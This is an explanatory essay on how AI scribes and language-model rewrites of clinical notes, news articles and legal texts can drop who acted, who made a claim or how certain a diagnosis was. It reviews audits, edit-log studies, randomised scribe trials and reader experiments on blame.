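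Even in a perfectly matched comparison, the index would not fit the claim about responsibility, because it mainly measures whether the patient is the subject of the sentence. "The patient reports chest pain and denies shortness of breath" scores 0, while "Chest pain reported. No shortness of breath." scores 2.0. "The patient received the wrong dose" would also score 0, although it leaves out who gave the dose.

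### Passives in other kinds of AI writing

Larger studies outside medicine and law suggest that models don't generally overuse the agentless passive. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 words or so of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared each continuation with the human author's own. GPT-4o used agentless passives about half as often as people did. But it used 2.1 times as many nominalizations, so Startari may be right about those.

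The texts included news, fiction, academic writing and speech, but no clinical notes or contracts, which matters because style depends heavily on the setting. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with human writing in five registers and found that the model closest to human style varied by register. A model that avoids the passive in a news story could still use it freely in a discharge summary.

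Counting passive verbs would also miss actors that disappear when a model removes pronouns. In a clinical note, "I" or "she" may be the only word that identifies who acted. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns when they edited people's essays, even with only minimal changes. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The study didn't check how often a lost pronoun was the only word identifying who acted, and many of the lost pronouns probably came from personal anecdotes.

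### When a missing actor misleads

The worry about hidden actors doesn't depend on Startari's indices, because a true and well-supported sentence can still leave the reader unable to tell who acted. But not every missing name has this effect. A drug chart may record who withheld a dose, and readers can often take the person who signed a note to be the one who acted. When a GP signs a note containing "Follow-up booked for next week", readers will correctly assume that the GP booked it. They are likely to make the same assumption about "It was decided to stop warfarin", even though the cardiologist made that decision. Both sentences are agentless passives, so counting such passives can't show which one is misleading. That requires comparing the note with the consultation.

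### News articles retold as summaries and stories

Park and colleagues made this kind of comparison and released the results as ReTold-2k. The dataset is based on 2,000 English-language news articles from seven regions, on subjects ranging from sport and trade to massacres. Three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rewrote the articles as summaries and as stories. The summaries had to stay close to the source. The stories were about 200 words long and took the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist or a neutral observer.

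The two models that hadn't written a text then compared it with the article. They looked for six kinds of distortion and quoted the passages behind each finding. For stories, they also decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. A victim narrating the story, for example, could leave out facts they had no way of knowing, but no viewpoint could justify changing who did what to whom. The table gives the average rates across judges, excluding changes they considered justified.

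| What the rewritten text lost or changed | Example | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or group behind a harmful act | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| The link between a cause and its effect | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| The roles of perpetrator and victim | The perpetrator takes the victim's place | 0.0% | 1.2% |
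| The source of a disputed claim | "Police said" disappears and the claim becomes a fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |

The stories lost the actor about six times as often as the summaries did. Yet agentless passives made up only 5.9% of the stories' predicates, compared with 9.6% in the summaries and 11.6% in the original articles. The stories would therefore have seemed the clearest about who acted if judged by agentless passives alone.

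One article reported that police had arrested a man in Cagliari, Italy, for allegedly raping his former partner after persuading her to come to his home. In the story, told by a neutral observer, the man invites her over to talk. Then, "As the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault." The sentence is active, but its subject is the conversation. Both judges found that it did not present the man as the person who committed the act.

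### How far the news result goes

Park and colleagues also checked the stories for statements that contradicted the articles. Excluding stories about neutral events such as diplomacy and sport, they found no contradictions in 562 of 1,445 stories. Of those 562, 34.0% had a distortion of responsibility according to at least one judge. That category covers the first three rows of the table, so many of these cases probably involve a broken link between cause and effect rather than a missing actor.

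The judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, or 4.8%. The true rate could be well above 4.8% if each judge missed real cases, or well below 34.0% if one judge was too quick to find fault. The judges also rarely agreed on a distortion across the whole collection, but the same contrast appeared. Both found a distortion of responsibility in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries.

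A contradiction check is also easier to pass than a fact check that requires support for every claim. The article about the Cagliari arrest apparently didn't describe a conversation escalating, so a stricter check might have marked that claim as Not Addressed, but it still wouldn't have detected that the man was missing.

Judges disagreed in 65.9% of the cases involving the perpetrator's responsibility and in only 2.7% of the other cases on responsibility. Judges recorded whom a distortion concerned only when they had found one, so cases where neither judge found a distortion seem to fall into the second group and count as agreement. Such cases would lower that group's disagreement rate however hard the rest were. Park and colleagues may therefore be too generous in concluding that the judges are competent and differ only where the question is hard.

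People also found the boundary difficult. The three researchers relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had split, and agreed only modestly on whether a distortion had occurred (kappa 0.38). In the 18 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether a change was justified, the researchers' agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.07). One researcher accepted 15 of the changes as justified and another accepted two.

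When a distortion concerned the perpetrator and the judges could tell its direction, it reduced the perpetrator's responsibility 67.4% of the time. However, stories told by bereaved relatives more often increased the perpetrator's responsibility than reduced it. Testing whether such wording changes how much readers blame someone would require experiments on readers.

These are news stories, and the instructions asked for vivid writing in a narrator's voice. A hospital summary or a digest of a judgment is much closer to the other condition, in which the actor was rarely left out. But the 1.4% figure can't be used to predict how often clinical notes omit the actor. News articles usually make the perpetrator of a harmful act prominent, while the person who changed a prescription may be mentioned only once, in passing, in a long consultation. The judges also looked only for missing actors behind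 harmful acts, so they might have ignored a note that omitted who made an ordinary clinical decision, even if that mattered later.

### Three accounts of one missed dose

Suppose a recorded ward discussion establishes that Dr Lee withheld a patient's evening dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, until a senior colleague could review a blood test. The review came late and the patient never received the dose. Dr Patel signs the note. An AI system could describe what happened in any of these ways:

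- "Dr Lee withheld the heparin."
- "The heparin was withheld."
- "A delay in review led to a missed dose."

The recording supports all three sentences. A claim-level fact check should pass the first two, and will probably pass the third because the review was late and the patient did miss a dose. But the third sentence presents a doctor's decision to withhold the drug as an administrative mishap, so a reader who wants to know whether withholding it was sensible won't learn that anyone chose to do it.

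An accurate tool for counting passive verbs flags the second sentence but not the third, which is active. Counting nominalizations would catch the third, because "delay" and "review" are nouns that name actions. It would also flag "Treatment brought improvement", which may not hide anything important.

An actor-by-actor comparison starts from the source, as a coverage check does:

1. List the actions that matter in the source, and who took each one, without looking at the draft.
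2. Find each action in the draft.
3. Check whether a reader of the draft would identify the same person.

The list for the heparin example has one essential entry, which is that Dr Lee withheld the dose. The second sentence keeps the action but omits Dr Lee, and the third omits both.

| Draft | Claim-level fact check | Passive counter | Actor-by-actor comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Lee withheld the heparin." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
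| "The heparin was withheld." | Passes | Flags the passive | Flags that Dr Lee is missing |
| "A delay in review led to a missed dose." | Probably passes | Passes | Flags that the decision and Dr Lee are missing |

The third step asks what a reader would conclude because the signature can fill a gap. In the note about the woman on warfarin, the consultation contains four actions by clinicians. The GP requests an endoscopy, books a follow-up and warns the patient about black stools, and the cardiologist stops the warfarin. Since the GP signs the note, readers will correctly attribute the endoscopy request and the follow-up. They will probably attribute the warfarin decision to the wrong doctor, and the warning is missing altogether. The note therefore conveys two of the four actions with the right actor:

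$$\frac{\text{actions conveyed with the right actor}}{\text{clinicians' actions that matter in the source}} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

The same note scored 6/6 for support and 6/10 for coverage. Neither number revealed the problem with the warfarin line.

This method needs a source that identifies who acted, and a recording may not. If a doctor says "we'll hold the heparin", the transcript doesn't show whose decision it was, so naming one person in the draft would be a guess. Software can also attribute a remark to the wrong speaker.

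The method also has no measured error rate in clinical notes or legal drafts. Park and colleagues' judges made a similar comparison between each story and its article and often disagreed, but they had to assess the whole text for six kinds of distortion at once. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges detected omissions better when they gave a separate verdict on each fact, so separate verdicts on each action might help here too.

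### When "patient reports" becomes a finding

The same comparison works for statements. The reviewer lists who said or observed each thing, then checks whether the draft presents it as coming from the same person. For example, if a patient tells a doctor that her ankles swell in the evening and the doctor doesn't examine them, the reviewer checks that the note records the swelling as the patient's report, not as the doctor's finding.

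| Draft | Claim-level fact check | Passive counter | Comparison of who said or saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient reports ankle swelling." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Ankle swelling", under Subjective | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the heading attributes it to the patient |
| "Ankle swelling", under Objective | Probably passes | Passes | Flags a patient's report presented as an observation |
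| "Ankle swelling was noted", under Objective | Probably passes | Flags the passive | Flags the same problem |

The second and third drafts use identical words under different headings, so no measure of their grammar can distinguish them. Startari's index would give both the maximum score of 3 because they are fragments. A fact check may discard the heading when it splits a note into claims. If it kept the heading and turned the line into "the clinician observed ankle swelling", it could catch the third draft, because the transcript doesn't support that claim.

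This error occurs in practice, as the census by Fox and colleagues shows with scribes that invented examinations. A related error adds a diagnosis. In *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), a clinician who had tried using a language model for notes complained that it would change "the child was anxious" to "the child has anxiety". This turns a description of how a child seemed on one occasion into something that reads like a disorder. Both sentences are active and have the child as their subject, so neither a passive counter nor the opacity index would detect the change.

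Clinicians sometimes remove the record of who said something when they edit an AI draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes at a California health system. Some drafts attributed an explanation to the patient, as in "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Clinicians deleted or reworded such clauses, in some cases replacing them with facts such as the current dose of a thyroid drug. That can make a note more useful, but the next doctor no longer learns what the patient thinks is wrong. An evaluation that used the clinician's final note as the reference would count the draft's attribution as surplus text.

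An edit can also keep the attribution but change the statement. One clinician replaced "she's doing okay" with "patient reports stable condition". A patient who says she is okay hasn't necessarily claimed that her condition is stable, so a reviewer has to compare the content as well as the speaker. Guo and colleagues recommend that scribe developers keep a clear boundary between what patients report and what clinicians conclude.

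The news experiment suggests that summaries are much more likely to omit the source of a claim than the actor behind a harmful act. Judges found a disputed claim restated as fact in 44.9% of summaries, but this average is imprecise because the standard deviation between judges was 24.5 percentage points. The higher rate in summaries than in stories may not be real, because every detection in a summary counted, whereas judges could excuse one in a story. Words that mark a source, such as "said" or "according to", were more frequent in summaries (0.65 per hundred words) than in stories (0.28), which suggests that summaries attribute claims more often.

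Even a rate well below 44.9% would matter in legal work, where the status of a statement can decide a case. If a judgment records that "the plaintiff alleged that the brakes had failed" and a summary says "the brakes failed", a lawyer could mistake the allegation for a finding by the court. A fact check that matches only the content would find the brake failure in the judgment and pass the claim. To catch the error, the reviewer has to record the plaintiff as the source and check whether the summary attributes the claim to the plaintiff.

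## Edit logs and trials of scribes in use

Clinicians can restore a lost attribution or a missing hedge before they sign a note. Some hospital record systems save both the scribe's draft and the signed note, so researchers can see what changed. These edit logs cover tens of thousands of notes about real patients, far more than any audit. But they don't include the conversation, so they can't show which version was right or what both versions left out.

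Several large log studies come from the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics have piloted two commercial scribes. Clinicians there can insert up to four AI-drafted sections into a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan.

### How software classifies edits

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, sorted the edits in four steps:

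1. Software scores how similar each sentence in the draft is to each sentence in the signed version.
2. Sentences that score at least 75 can form a pair. A draft sentence without a partner counts as a deletion, and a signed sentence without a partner counts as an insertion.
3. Paired sentences count as unchanged if they are identical or score at least 97. The other pairs count as replacements.
4. A word-by-word comparison of each replacement finds the words that the clinician removed and added.

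Suppose the GP in the invented consultation corrects the scribe's note before signing it.

| Draft | Signed note | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow-up booked for next week." | "Follow-up booked for next week." | Unchanged |
| "Endoscopy requested for stomach ulcer." | "Endoscopy requested for possible stomach ulcer." | Replacement |
| Nothing | "Penicillin allergy: facial swelling." | Insertion |
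| "It was decided to stop warfarin." | "Cardiologist stopped warfarin by phone." | One deletion and one insertion |

The last row shows a single correction, but the two sentences have too little in common for the software to pair them, so an analysis of replacements alone would leave it out. In the sections that Zhou and colleagues studied, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542. Replacements made up only about 12% of the edited sentences.

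### Hedges in the replaced text

Zhou and colleagues searched the replaced text in 62,811 pairs of sections for 536 hedging terms. In 4,803 sections, the replaced text had no hedging term before the edit and at least one afterwards. The opposite happened in 3,135. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times. They conclude that clinicians tend to make the text they rewrite more tentative.

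The tendency is slight. About 90% of sections had no hedging-related replacement. Of the 5,956 sections that shifted, 58% became more uncertain and 42% more certain. The 71 swaps amount to only about one for every 885 sections.

The word list also makes the result hard to interpret. Three reviewers labelled 386 of its terms as uncertain, 46 as certain and the rest as neutral. Eight of the ten most common swaps contain "or" or "if", both of which are on the list. But "if" need not express doubt about the diagnosis, as in "Return if the pain gets worse".

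With so many more uncertain terms than certain ones, almost any added text is likely to look like added doubt. The replaced text did grow, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Hedging terms in it rose from 6,990 to 10,381. As a share of all the words, they barely changed:

$$\frac{6{,}990}{62{,}811 \times 3.8} \approx 2.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10{,}381}{62{,}811 \times 5.45} \approx 3.0\%$$

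So clinicians mostly wrote more words, with hedges about as common as before.

The scoring has a fault that works in the other direction. It counts each term as +1 for uncertain, 0 for neutral or −1 for certain, with no degrees in between. "Likely" is on the uncertain list and "possibly" almost certainly is too, so the most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", would score zero even though it plainly weakens the claim.

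A larger gap is that Zhou and colleagues do not report how many hedging terms were in the sentences clinicians deleted. Inserted text contained 77,981 such terms, more than seven times as many as clinicians added in replacements. Without a count for deletions, it is unclear whether the signed notes were more or less tentative overall than the drafts.

People can judge the meaning of edits better by reading them than by using a word list. In a study of 200 notes, Guo and colleagues had eight coders classify 713 edits by hand. Only 29 edits (4.1%) changed how certain the text was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". Edits to clinical content were much more common, with 40% involving tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. One clinician corrected a dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to 500 mg.

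### Lay and clinical vocabulary

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians translate everyday language in AI scribes' drafts into medical terms. The study compared 71,173 pairs of draft and finalized note sections from 241 clinicians, using a dictionary that links lay terms to clinical ones.

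Lay terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1% between draft and signed note, so the lay share of all matched terms hardly changed, going from 45.8% to 46.1%. Cho and colleagues infer that clinicians mainly condense and reorganise the drafts.

Some of that shortening may come from sections that clinicians didn't use. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, started with 98,331 pairs of sections from the same health system and excluded 32,034 because the signed version was empty. In the remaining pairs, average length rose slightly, from 205.4 to 209.5 words. Cho and colleagues don't mention excluding empty sections. If they included them, sections that clinicians left out entirely could account for most of the nearly 30% fall in length.

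Cho and colleagues also looked for direct translations. They counted a swap as confirmed if a lay term disappeared from a section and its dictionary partner appeared there for the first time. This happened in 4,114 sections, or 5.8%. These swaps made up a small share of all lay-term deletions. The paper reports 1.2%, although its counts for each section type imply about 0.7%.

Many of the confirmed swaps have little to do with register. The most frequent included "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug". "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in only 10 sections. "Flu shot" became "vaccine" in 11, a change that sounds more clinical but no longer identifies the vaccine. The method can also pair unrelated edits, such as when a clinician deletes "sugar" from a sentence about diet and adds "glucose" to one about a blood test.

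### Clinicians' reasons for editing

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at UC Irvine, most of them heavy users of the scribe. When explaining their edits, 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies, 25 adding detail their specialty needs, 25 meeting billing, legal or evidence standards, and 26 making the note more professional or quicker to review. This suggests that most of them edit for reasons other than accuracy, but because these are counts of clinicians rather than edits, they don't show that corrections are the rarest kind of edit.

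Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion ended up in the patient's note. A draft can also list a urinary drug under the wrong condition, which makes it look as if the clinician chose the wrong treatment.

The same edit can have quite different causes. Suppose a draft blames a patient's nerve damage on diabetes, and the doctor changes "due to" to "likely due to". The interviews suggest three explanations:

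- The doctor said "likely" and the scribe dropped it, so the edit corrects an error. One clinician complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive".
- The doctor spoke plainly to the patient but wants the record to allow for other causes. The draft was faithful to the conversation.
- The doctor wants legal protection. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis changed.

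An edit log looks the same in all three cases. A hospital would overstate the error rate if it counted every edit as a scribe error, and would miss real errors if it treated every added hedge as a matter of style. To tell the cases apart, someone has to compare the edit with the recording or ask the doctor soon afterwards.

### Drafts that clinicians left alone

Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians by how much they edited. Four clinicians made no measurable change to any section, although each contributed more than ten sections. The study measured edits by the number of lay and clinical terms, so a clinician who corrected only a dose would appear to have changed nothing. Even if these four signed every draft unchanged, the log can't show how closely they read the drafts. The same problem applies to the unchanged notes in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues.

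Few edits can also mean that clinicians have adapted to the scribe. A doctor who learns to say examination findings aloud has less to add later. This can improve the draft, but some doctors find it uncomfortable. One clinician in Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, described feeling awkward about stating findings in front of the patient.

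### Notes before and after a scribe arrives

Edit logs compare a signed note with its draft, so they can't show how the clinician would have written the note unaided. If a doctor signs a long, formal draft unedited, the log records no change, even if the doctor would never have written the note that way. To detect this, researchers have to compare signed notes with ones written before the scribe was introduced.

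In a preprint, Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) studied 6,026 outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system that introduced two scribes, DAX and Abridge. They matched notes from before and after the introduction, compared each clinician's notes with that same clinician's own, and reviewed 50 pairs by hand to check the automated measurements.

The history section changed most. With both scribes, the section and its sentences and clauses became longer, and grammatically related words were farther apart. Its vocabulary became more complex but less ambiguous, and the text became easier for a language model to predict. Changes in the assessment and plan were smaller and less consistent, which Li and colleagues attribute to that section's more structured format.

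These measures assess the writing but not its accuracy. A history that flows well could score the same whether or not it contains an invented symptom. The visits before and after also involved different conversations, so comparing their notes can't show what a particular note omitted.

At the University of Pennsylvania, Duggan and colleagues followed 46 clinicians before and after they began using DAX. The total length of their notes rose by 20.6%, or 15.5% after adjustment for workload and other factors, while the share they typed by hand fell from 11.2% to 7.9%. One clinician complained that the scribe used lay terms instead of medical ones, and another found its language "too formal/professorial". A note could have both faults if it put a patient's everyday words in stiff, elaborate sentences. Although notes grew longer overall, a third clinician said that the scribe sometimes reduced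 a long conversation to one or two sentences.

### What the randomised trials measured

In a before-and-after study, some other change at the hospital can look like an effect of the scribe. Randomised trials address this by randomly assigning who gets the scribe, or when they get it. The trials published in 2025 and 2026 were designed mainly to test whether scribes save time and reduce burnout.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (*NEJM AI*), Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave Abridge to 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin in three waves, with start times assigned at random. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and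 colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at an academic medical centre use two scribes one after the other, in random order.

| Trial | Main results | How it measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Time writing notes fell 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care. DAX made no significant difference. | Physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies |
| Afshar and Baumann | Burnout fell. The rise in professional fulfilment was not significant. | Quality scores for 7,966 notes, apparently from an LLM judge |
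| Chowdhury and colleagues | Product B satisfied clinicians more than product A and saved 3.2 more minutes a day. | No error measure among the outcomes in the abstract |

Physicians in Lukac's study rated the frequency of inaccuracies at 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". One doctor might choose that word after seeing three errors in 100 notes and another after seeing 20, so the ratings don't give an error rate. They also leave out errors the physicians missed. The published averages cover only the two scribe groups, so they don't show whether notes written without an AI scribe had fewer errors.

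The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians used a scribe in about a third of their visits, roughly 15,000, so obvious and immediate harm seems to have been rare. But the trial lasted only two months. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the harm may come a year later at a different hospital, and nobody may trace it back to the scribe. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says the researchers want longer studies at several institutions that also measure quality of care.

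In Wisconsin, the notes scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, a rating that covered major omissions. The project's toolkit includes an LLM judge for rating documentation. If that judge produced the thoroughness score, the score is weak evidence that the notes left out nothing major, because Fox and colleagues found that such judges often fail to detect a missing fact. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can update the scribe without notice, so the version in week 15 of a trial may differ from the one in week 2.

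### Why saved time doesn't show that a note is safe

The main outcomes in these trials can improve while the record gets worse. The invented note about the woman on warfarin omits four facts that matter, including her penicillin allergy. If adding them would take the GP a minute, signing the draft without them counts as a minute saved. A GP who hasn't noticed the omissions may also feel less burdened and more satisfied with the scribe.

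Time can also fall because the draft was good and needed little work. Reviewers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing a random sample of signed notes from each group with recordings of the visits. The group without scribes would need recordings too, since doctors writing unaided also leave things out. This comparison would test the notes that go into the record, including any corrections the clinician made.

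Less burnout is a benefit in itself, and a less exhausted doctor might check notes more carefully. The trials don't show whether that happened, and they don't show that scribes made records less safe.

### Patients who read their notes

US patients can now read most of their clinical notes online, so a change that helps a colleague can make the note harder for the patient to understand. One clinician interviewed at UC Irvine wanted the scribe to write "patient denies melena" when a patient said they had no black stools. Another doctor will understand "melena" at once, but the patient may not know that it means black stools.

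The evidence on readability is mixed. Li and colleagues found more complex vocabulary in the history section after clinicians began using scribes. In Wisconsin, patients whose clinicians used the scribe described the notes as more readable, thorough and useful, but only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part. The two results are compatible, because a long sentence can be easier to follow than a string of abbreviations. Neither study reports testing whether patients understood their notes correctly.

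Clinicians' edits can make the wording of a note less respectful. Zhou and colleagues searched for 251 stigmatising terms and found at least one in 21.4% of draft sections and 24.0% of signed ones. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account) 11 times.

But the most common term on the list was "control", which has many harmless uses in medicine. The term clinicians added most often was "states", as in "the patient states". That wording can sound sceptical, but it also shows the next doctor that the information came from the patient. Afshar and Baumann report stigmatising language in only 12 of 7,966 notes. The notes came from different hospitals, but such a large gap probably has more to do with how each team defined stigmatising language.

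### Later clinicians

The changes that matter most to the next clinician are probably those that affect how certain a diagnosis sounds. One UC Irvine clinician said that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor explicitly says that the tests are meant to confirm it. Others described drafts that split one condition into several diagnoses or listed old diagnoses in the current assessment. A doctor who later reads such a note might treat a suspected diagnosis as confirmed or investigate a problem the patient no longer has.

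Length also matters because a longer history takes more time to search. The logs and before-and-after studies show that these features of the text vary, but they did not track whether this changed later clinicians' decisions. Li's finding that the assessment and plan changed less than the history is mildly reassuring, since that section contains the diagnosis and treatment. But the finding is an average across thousands of notes, so dropping the word "possible" from one note would hardly affect it.

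### Billing

A hedge can affect what a clinic bills for. Under US coding rules for outpatient visits, if the doctor describes a diagnosis as "probable" or "suspected", the clinic should code the symptoms instead. If a scribe turns "possible stomach ulcer" into "stomach ulcer", the note appears to support a diagnosis that the doctor hasn't made.

Extra detail can also support a higher charge or an insurer's approval. A neurosurgeon at UC Irvine described making sure the history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for the insurer to approve an operation. An oncology clinician said billing required more detail about consent than a doctor would naturally say to a patient. Clinicians therefore add some details for the payer, even if the draft covered everything that mattered for care.

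There is more direct evidence on billing than on either group of readers. In the Wisconsin trial, Afshar and Baumann report that notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 for compliance with diagnosis coding, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. The score measures how well the notes matched the final billing diagnosis. It can't show that the diagnosis was right, because a note and a bill can both list an ulcer that nobody has confirmed.

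Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, summarise Holmgren and colleagues' study of 1,565 physicians. Physicians who adopted a scribe billed for 1.81 more relative value units (the units US payers use to set fees) a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which would account for some of the increase, and insurers did not reject more of their claims. This is only limited reassurance about accuracy, because insurers usually judge a claim from the paperwork, and a claim may look sound even if the note describes an examination that never took place.

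## Experiments on how wording changes readers' judgements

If a note records a suspected ulcer as an ulcer, the error does harm only when somebody reads the note and acts on it. Audits and edit logs don't record what readers decide after reading a document. Researchers can study this step by writing two versions of the same account, randomly assigning readers to one of them and comparing the readers' decisions. Two well-known experiments of this kind, on blame for an accident and on pain treatment, used texts written by people. Experiments with AI-written text mostly test whether readers catch errors or follow wrong advice, and rarely change the wording alone.

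### One restaurant fire in two versions

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The first version is agentive, meaning that a person is the subject of the verbs describing the damage, and the second is non-agentive. The two versions otherwise used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

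| Experiment | Readers | Judgement | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Payment towards $1,500 of damage | $935 | $689 |
| Fire, with a panel's view of the blame | 179 students | Payment towards $1,500 of damage | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl incident | 589 people online | Share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
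| Super Bowl incident | 589 people online | Fine, out of $550,000 | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The first experiment's effects were about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for payment). If you picked one reader from each group at random, the reader of the agentive version would assign more blame roughly 65% of the time.

In the second experiment, the students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs Smith. Moving from the panel's lowest rating to its highest added $549 to the payment, and agentive wording added $153, more than a quarter as much.

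The two versions don't give the same facts. "The candle toppled" leaves open whether Mrs Smith knocked it over, so readers may blame her less because the account is vaguer. The third experiment, on the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, partly addresses this problem. About two-thirds of the participants watched the video as well as reading about it, and the wording still affected how much they blamed Timberlake. But "he unfastened a snap" also sounds more deliberate than "a snap unfastened", and six seconds of video can't establish what he intended.

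Fausey and Boroditsky point out that they did not compare the active voice with the passive. Their result is therefore more directly relevant to "A delay in review led to a missed dose" than to "The heparin was withheld". It also fits the news stories in which models left out the person responsible for a harmful act.

The evidence on passives is weaker. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee analysed over 22,000 posts to a forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Posters' use of the first-person passive differed with the verdict, but this may be because people who know they are at fault write differently.

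In London trials between 1674 and 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases where the record contained the agentive phrase "burned it" and 57% where it contained "it burned". Witnesses may have chosen the agentive phrase because the defendant was more clearly guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports that explanation, because it found that people who thought an act was intentional were more likely to describe it agentively.

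### Replications in English and Croatian

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated the first two experiments with American adults and Croatian students in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022). The American results matched the originals. Posavec's master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (2023), gives the effects in the first experiment as 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for payment. Among the Croatian students, the effect on blame was only 0.18, and wording made no significant difference to payment in either experiment.

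The American replication used the same restaurant fire. A 2019 conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, used it too and also found an effect. Posavec tested descriptions of 13 new accidents on 462 Croatian speakers. Wording significantly affected blame in four of the accidents and punishment in none. Both the language and the stories had changed, so it isn't clear whether wording would have had more effect on judgements of the new accidents in English. The effect looks reliable for one story in English, but it may not be as large in a hospital incident or a contract dispute.

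Few readers seem to notice what is going on. Of the 472 people who finished Posavec's survey, only two guessed the hypothesis.

Naming the person who acted doesn't always make that person look worse. Posavec cites an experiment by Wang and McGlone in which readers judged behaviour less harmful and less intentional when the apology for it named who acted. A doctor who writes "I withheld the heparin" might therefore get a more sympathetic reading than one who blames a delay, though the experiment didn't involve medical records.

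*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment in which 122 students read that "Dr. A.I." had given dangerous health advice. The wording presented the AI either as the one acting or as a tool. Average ratings of responsibility did not differ between the versions. A more detailed analysis found that presenting the AI as the one acting shifted some responsibility from the company to the AI, but the effects depended on how much experience with AI the students had. The evidence is weak because the sample was small.

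### Two notes about a patient in pain

Goddu and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 233 medical students and 180 residents (doctors in specialist training) to read either a neutral or a stigmatising note about a hypothetical 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Joule reproduces a matching sentence from each note. The neutral one gives the number of attacks he has each year and mentions that he typically needs opioids in the emergency department (ED). The stigmatising one reads, "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently".

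Readers of the stigmatising note had a more negative attitude towards the patient, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for the neutral note. The residents also chose weaker treatment for his pain after the stigmatising note, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, where higher means stronger treatment, compared with 5.3 after the neutral one. These figures come from *Correction to: Do Words Matter?*, because the original abstract had the wrong ones.

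The experiment by Goddu and colleagues is the best evidence that the wording of a medical record can change a treatment decision. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one phrase, because the notes differed in about 20 places, and some of the differences were irrelevant details, such as the patient having been with friends outside a McDonald's. The stigmatising language came from real records, but the experiment put a lot of it into one note, so a typical note may have less effect. The patient was also imaginary, and the residents chose from a short list of treatments.

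Many readers of the stigmatising note didn't notice its tone, and 45% thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude towards the patient. Goddu told Johns Hopkins Medicine in *Broken Records* (2018) that others could pick out the loaded phrases when the researchers asked about them. By then, the residents had already chosen the treatment.

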